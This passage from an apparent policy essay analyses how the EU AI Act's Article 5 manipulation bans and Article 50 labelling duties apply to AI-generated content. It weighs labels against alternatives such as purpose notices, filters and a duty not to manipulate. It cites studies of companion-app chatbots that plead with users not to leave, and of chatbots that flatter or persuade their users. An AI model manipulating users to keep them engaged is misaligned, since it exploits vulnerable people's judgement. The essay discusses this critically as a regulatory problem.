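A correctly labelled system can still be illegal. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
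- People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that distort behaviour by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking Article 50.

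A scam that uses a cloned voice to beg a grandmother for her savings would clearly qualify. A companion app that begs a lonely user not to leave is a harder case. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, such pleas delayed people by less than half a minute on average, which is hardly significant harm. The harm could become significant if the app did this every night for a year and the user gave up sleep or friends. But an authority would then have to show that the pleas impaired the user's judgement, and that the user would otherwise have left despite enjoying the company.

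The word "purposefully" may also be a problem. A company could argue that its model picked up the plea in training and that nobody intended manipulation. The authority could answer that the law also covers systems whose *effect* is to distort behaviour, but "purposefully" describes the technique rather than its effect.

The list of protected vulnerabilities does not include grief or loneliness, though some grieving people would qualify because of their age or situation. A campaign that targeted recently bereaved parents could meet the working definition of manipulation for emotional content and still fall outside both bans, particularly if each parent donated only a small amount.

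### Five reasons for disclosure

The European Commission justifies Article 50 partly as a protection against deception, fraud and manipulation, and partly as a way to help people make informed decisions. Supporters of labels also want fair credit for human makers and a way to trace harmful content. These aims rest on different premises, so an experiment that weakens the case for one may not affect the others.

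Preventing deception is a reason for labels if people would otherwise have false beliefs about authorship, if those beliefs matter to them, and if the label corrects them. Readers generally assume that a human wrote a personal email, but this assumption is much weaker for anonymous policy messages. People may also care who wrote a love song but not who wrote the music in a lift. A label can only correct the beliefs of people it reaches, and on platforms it probably informs only a small minority. It doesn't have to change how they feel about the content, since a listener who learns that AI wrote a song is no longer deceived, even if they love it just as much.

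The argument from choice depends on some people wanting to choose by authorship, being entitled to do so, and finding out who or what the author is early enough. Many people do want this choice, including those in Rubin's study who would rather wait for a human reply than get an AI one immediately. A label can serve them without affecting anyone else, just as a vegetarian label is useful even if most diners ignore it. The label has to come before the choice, which is a reason to put it on the ticket.

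Fair credit has a moral side and an economic one. Someone who writes a song deserves recognition, and loses some of it if audiences can't tell that work from a machine's. An accurate label helps restore that recognition even if nobody's enjoyment changes. But it protects musicians' incomes only if customers also buy or play different songs. The evidence for that is weak, because readers who thought ChatGPT had written a story offered about as much to finish reading it as those who thought a human had. An AI label also gives no credit to the singer whose style the system copied. Naming the people who contributed to a work would do more for them.

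To trace content, an investigator needs a mark that survives copying, software that can read it and enough information to find the source, but no audience has to see the mark. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) quotes a recital to the AI Act that includes "appropriate traceability" in the meaning of transparency. Yet the Act only requires marks to show that AI made or altered the content. The European Commission's Code makes details of when and how optional, whereas China requires information that identifies the service. China's marks are therefore more useful to someone tracing a fake charity appeal, but also to a government tracing a dissident's satire.

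The hope that labels help people resist influence depends on three assumptions: that a message works partly because people think a human made it, that the label removes this belief, and that people decide better once the message affects them less. The first assumption has little support for written policy arguments, since an AI label did not measurably reduce their effect. It has more support for stories and comforting messages. But even there the third assumption is doubtful, because a label can weaken welcome comfort or a true story as easily as a misleading one. Chatbot users who already know they are talking to AI have no false belief for a label to remove.

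The first four reasons for disclosure would mostly still hold even if every experiment found that labels didn't change people's feelings or opinions. The main exception is the economic argument for fair credit, which would be weaker. But these reasons don't justify labeling everything. The need to trace content supports hidden marks, and the aim of preventing deception supports visible labels mainly where people are likely to be wrong about something they care about.

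### Objections

One objection is that disclosure penalizes people for being honest, as it did the email senders who admitted using AI. A rule that relies on people to declare their own AI use therefore rewards those who break it, unless enforcement is likely. New York's actual-knowledge requirement could similarly reward advertisers who don't ask how an agency made their film, since they would have less to disclose.

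Automatic marks reduce this problem because the generator adds them whether or not the user is honest, although someone determined to hide AI use can try to remove them or use software that adds none. The experiment with Airbnb profiles suggests that wider use of AI could also reduce the penalty, but those who disclose first would still face it.

Labels may also stigmatise people who used AI only for help. If a migrant writes a speech in her second language and asks AI to correct it, a label may lead her audience to think AI wrote most of it. The law partly addresses this, since tools that perform standard editing need not mark their output. The European Commission's Code also encourages deployers to say what AI changed, and the editorial exception means that much AI-assisted writing on public affairs needs no label.

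More precise labels may not remove the stigma, however, since people were trusted less even when they disclosed only AI proofreading. This objection is weaker against a description such as "actor's face altered with AI" than against a single label for all AI use, because the description leaves the audience less to guess.

Labels can also reassure people falsely if they make unlabelled fakes more believable. The German experiment with mock Instagram posts did not prove this effect, but it remains plausible. European law adds to the danger by allowing much AI content to go unlabelled, including some newspaper articles written entirely by AI and some deepfakes posted from private accounts. If people think the law requires a label on everything AI makes, they will wrongly conclude that unlabelled content was not made by AI.

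Readers may also mistake a label for a warning that the content is false, although the Code states that labels concern artificial origin and not trustworthiness. AI labels made even true headlines seem less accurate. A public campaign about the new icon could explain that AI-made content can be accurate and that unlabelled content can be AI-made.

### Alternatives to authorship labels

Disclosing a message's purpose has the best experimental support for reducing persuasion. The notice that revealed a chatbot's aim and instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence, though an ordinary statement of purpose might reduce it less. Purpose notices don't always work, since warnings that a chatbot flattered its users barely reduced the influence of its advice. Article 50 does not require a statement of purpose.

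It is less clear whether naming the sponsor would reduce persuasion. Everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew that the chatbot represented a campaign, so the results can't show how much people's views would have changed if they hadn't known. The European Commission's guidelines already say that AI agents, which act on someone's behalf, should reveal whom they represent. Naming the sponsor is useful even if it doesn't reduce persuasion, because it shows people whom to hold responsible.

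A company could also disclose that it has tailored a message to the reader. Personal information added very little to the effect of political chatbots, so a notice about tailoring would have little effect to counteract. Personalised stories and appeals that exploit a bereavement may be more powerful. In those cases, forbidding the use of the sensitive information would protect people more reliably than telling them it was used, since someone in acute grief may be unable to discount the message.

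Filters let people set a preference once instead of checking every work for a label. Deezer, for example, lets listeners filter out AI music. But filters depend on detection, which is still patchy. They may also hide works that users would have liked, since even people who dislike AI art often chose an AI image as their favourite in the picture quiz. Some would happily give up such favourites, but others might change their minds if they heard or saw the work first, so a filter should be optional and easy to switch off.

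Limits on emotional sensing would prevent one kind of influence, whereas disclosure only tells people about it. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety reasons, but mostly permits it elsewhere with notice and other safeguards. The headset experiment is too small to show whether notice protects anyone. Wei and colleagues recommend a right to refuse the sensing and keep the service. Such a right would not depend on people's ability to resist a chatbot that can measure their pulse. However, some helpful uses, such as detecting that a user is panicking, would stop working for people who refuse.

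A direct duty not to manipulate users is best suited to companion apps, because the people who use them already know they are talking to AI. A regulator could require an app to let users leave without pressure once they say goodbye, unless someone may be in danger. The regulator could check compliance with simulated conversations like those De Freitas and colleagues ran. One app in their audit never tried to keep the user from leaving, so the standard is achievable.

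Such a specific duty would be easier to enforce than the AI Act's ban, because nobody would have to prove significant harm or the company's intentions. European consumer law falls between the two. It prohibits unfair commercial practices that distort an average consumer's decisions, without requiring significant harm, but a regulator would still have to argue that a plea in a chat is such a practice. A specific duty is easier to evade, since a company forbidden to beg users to stay may find another tactic that the rule does not mention. The tactic that kept people longest was a hint rather than a plea, so regulators would need to test for more than obvious pleading.
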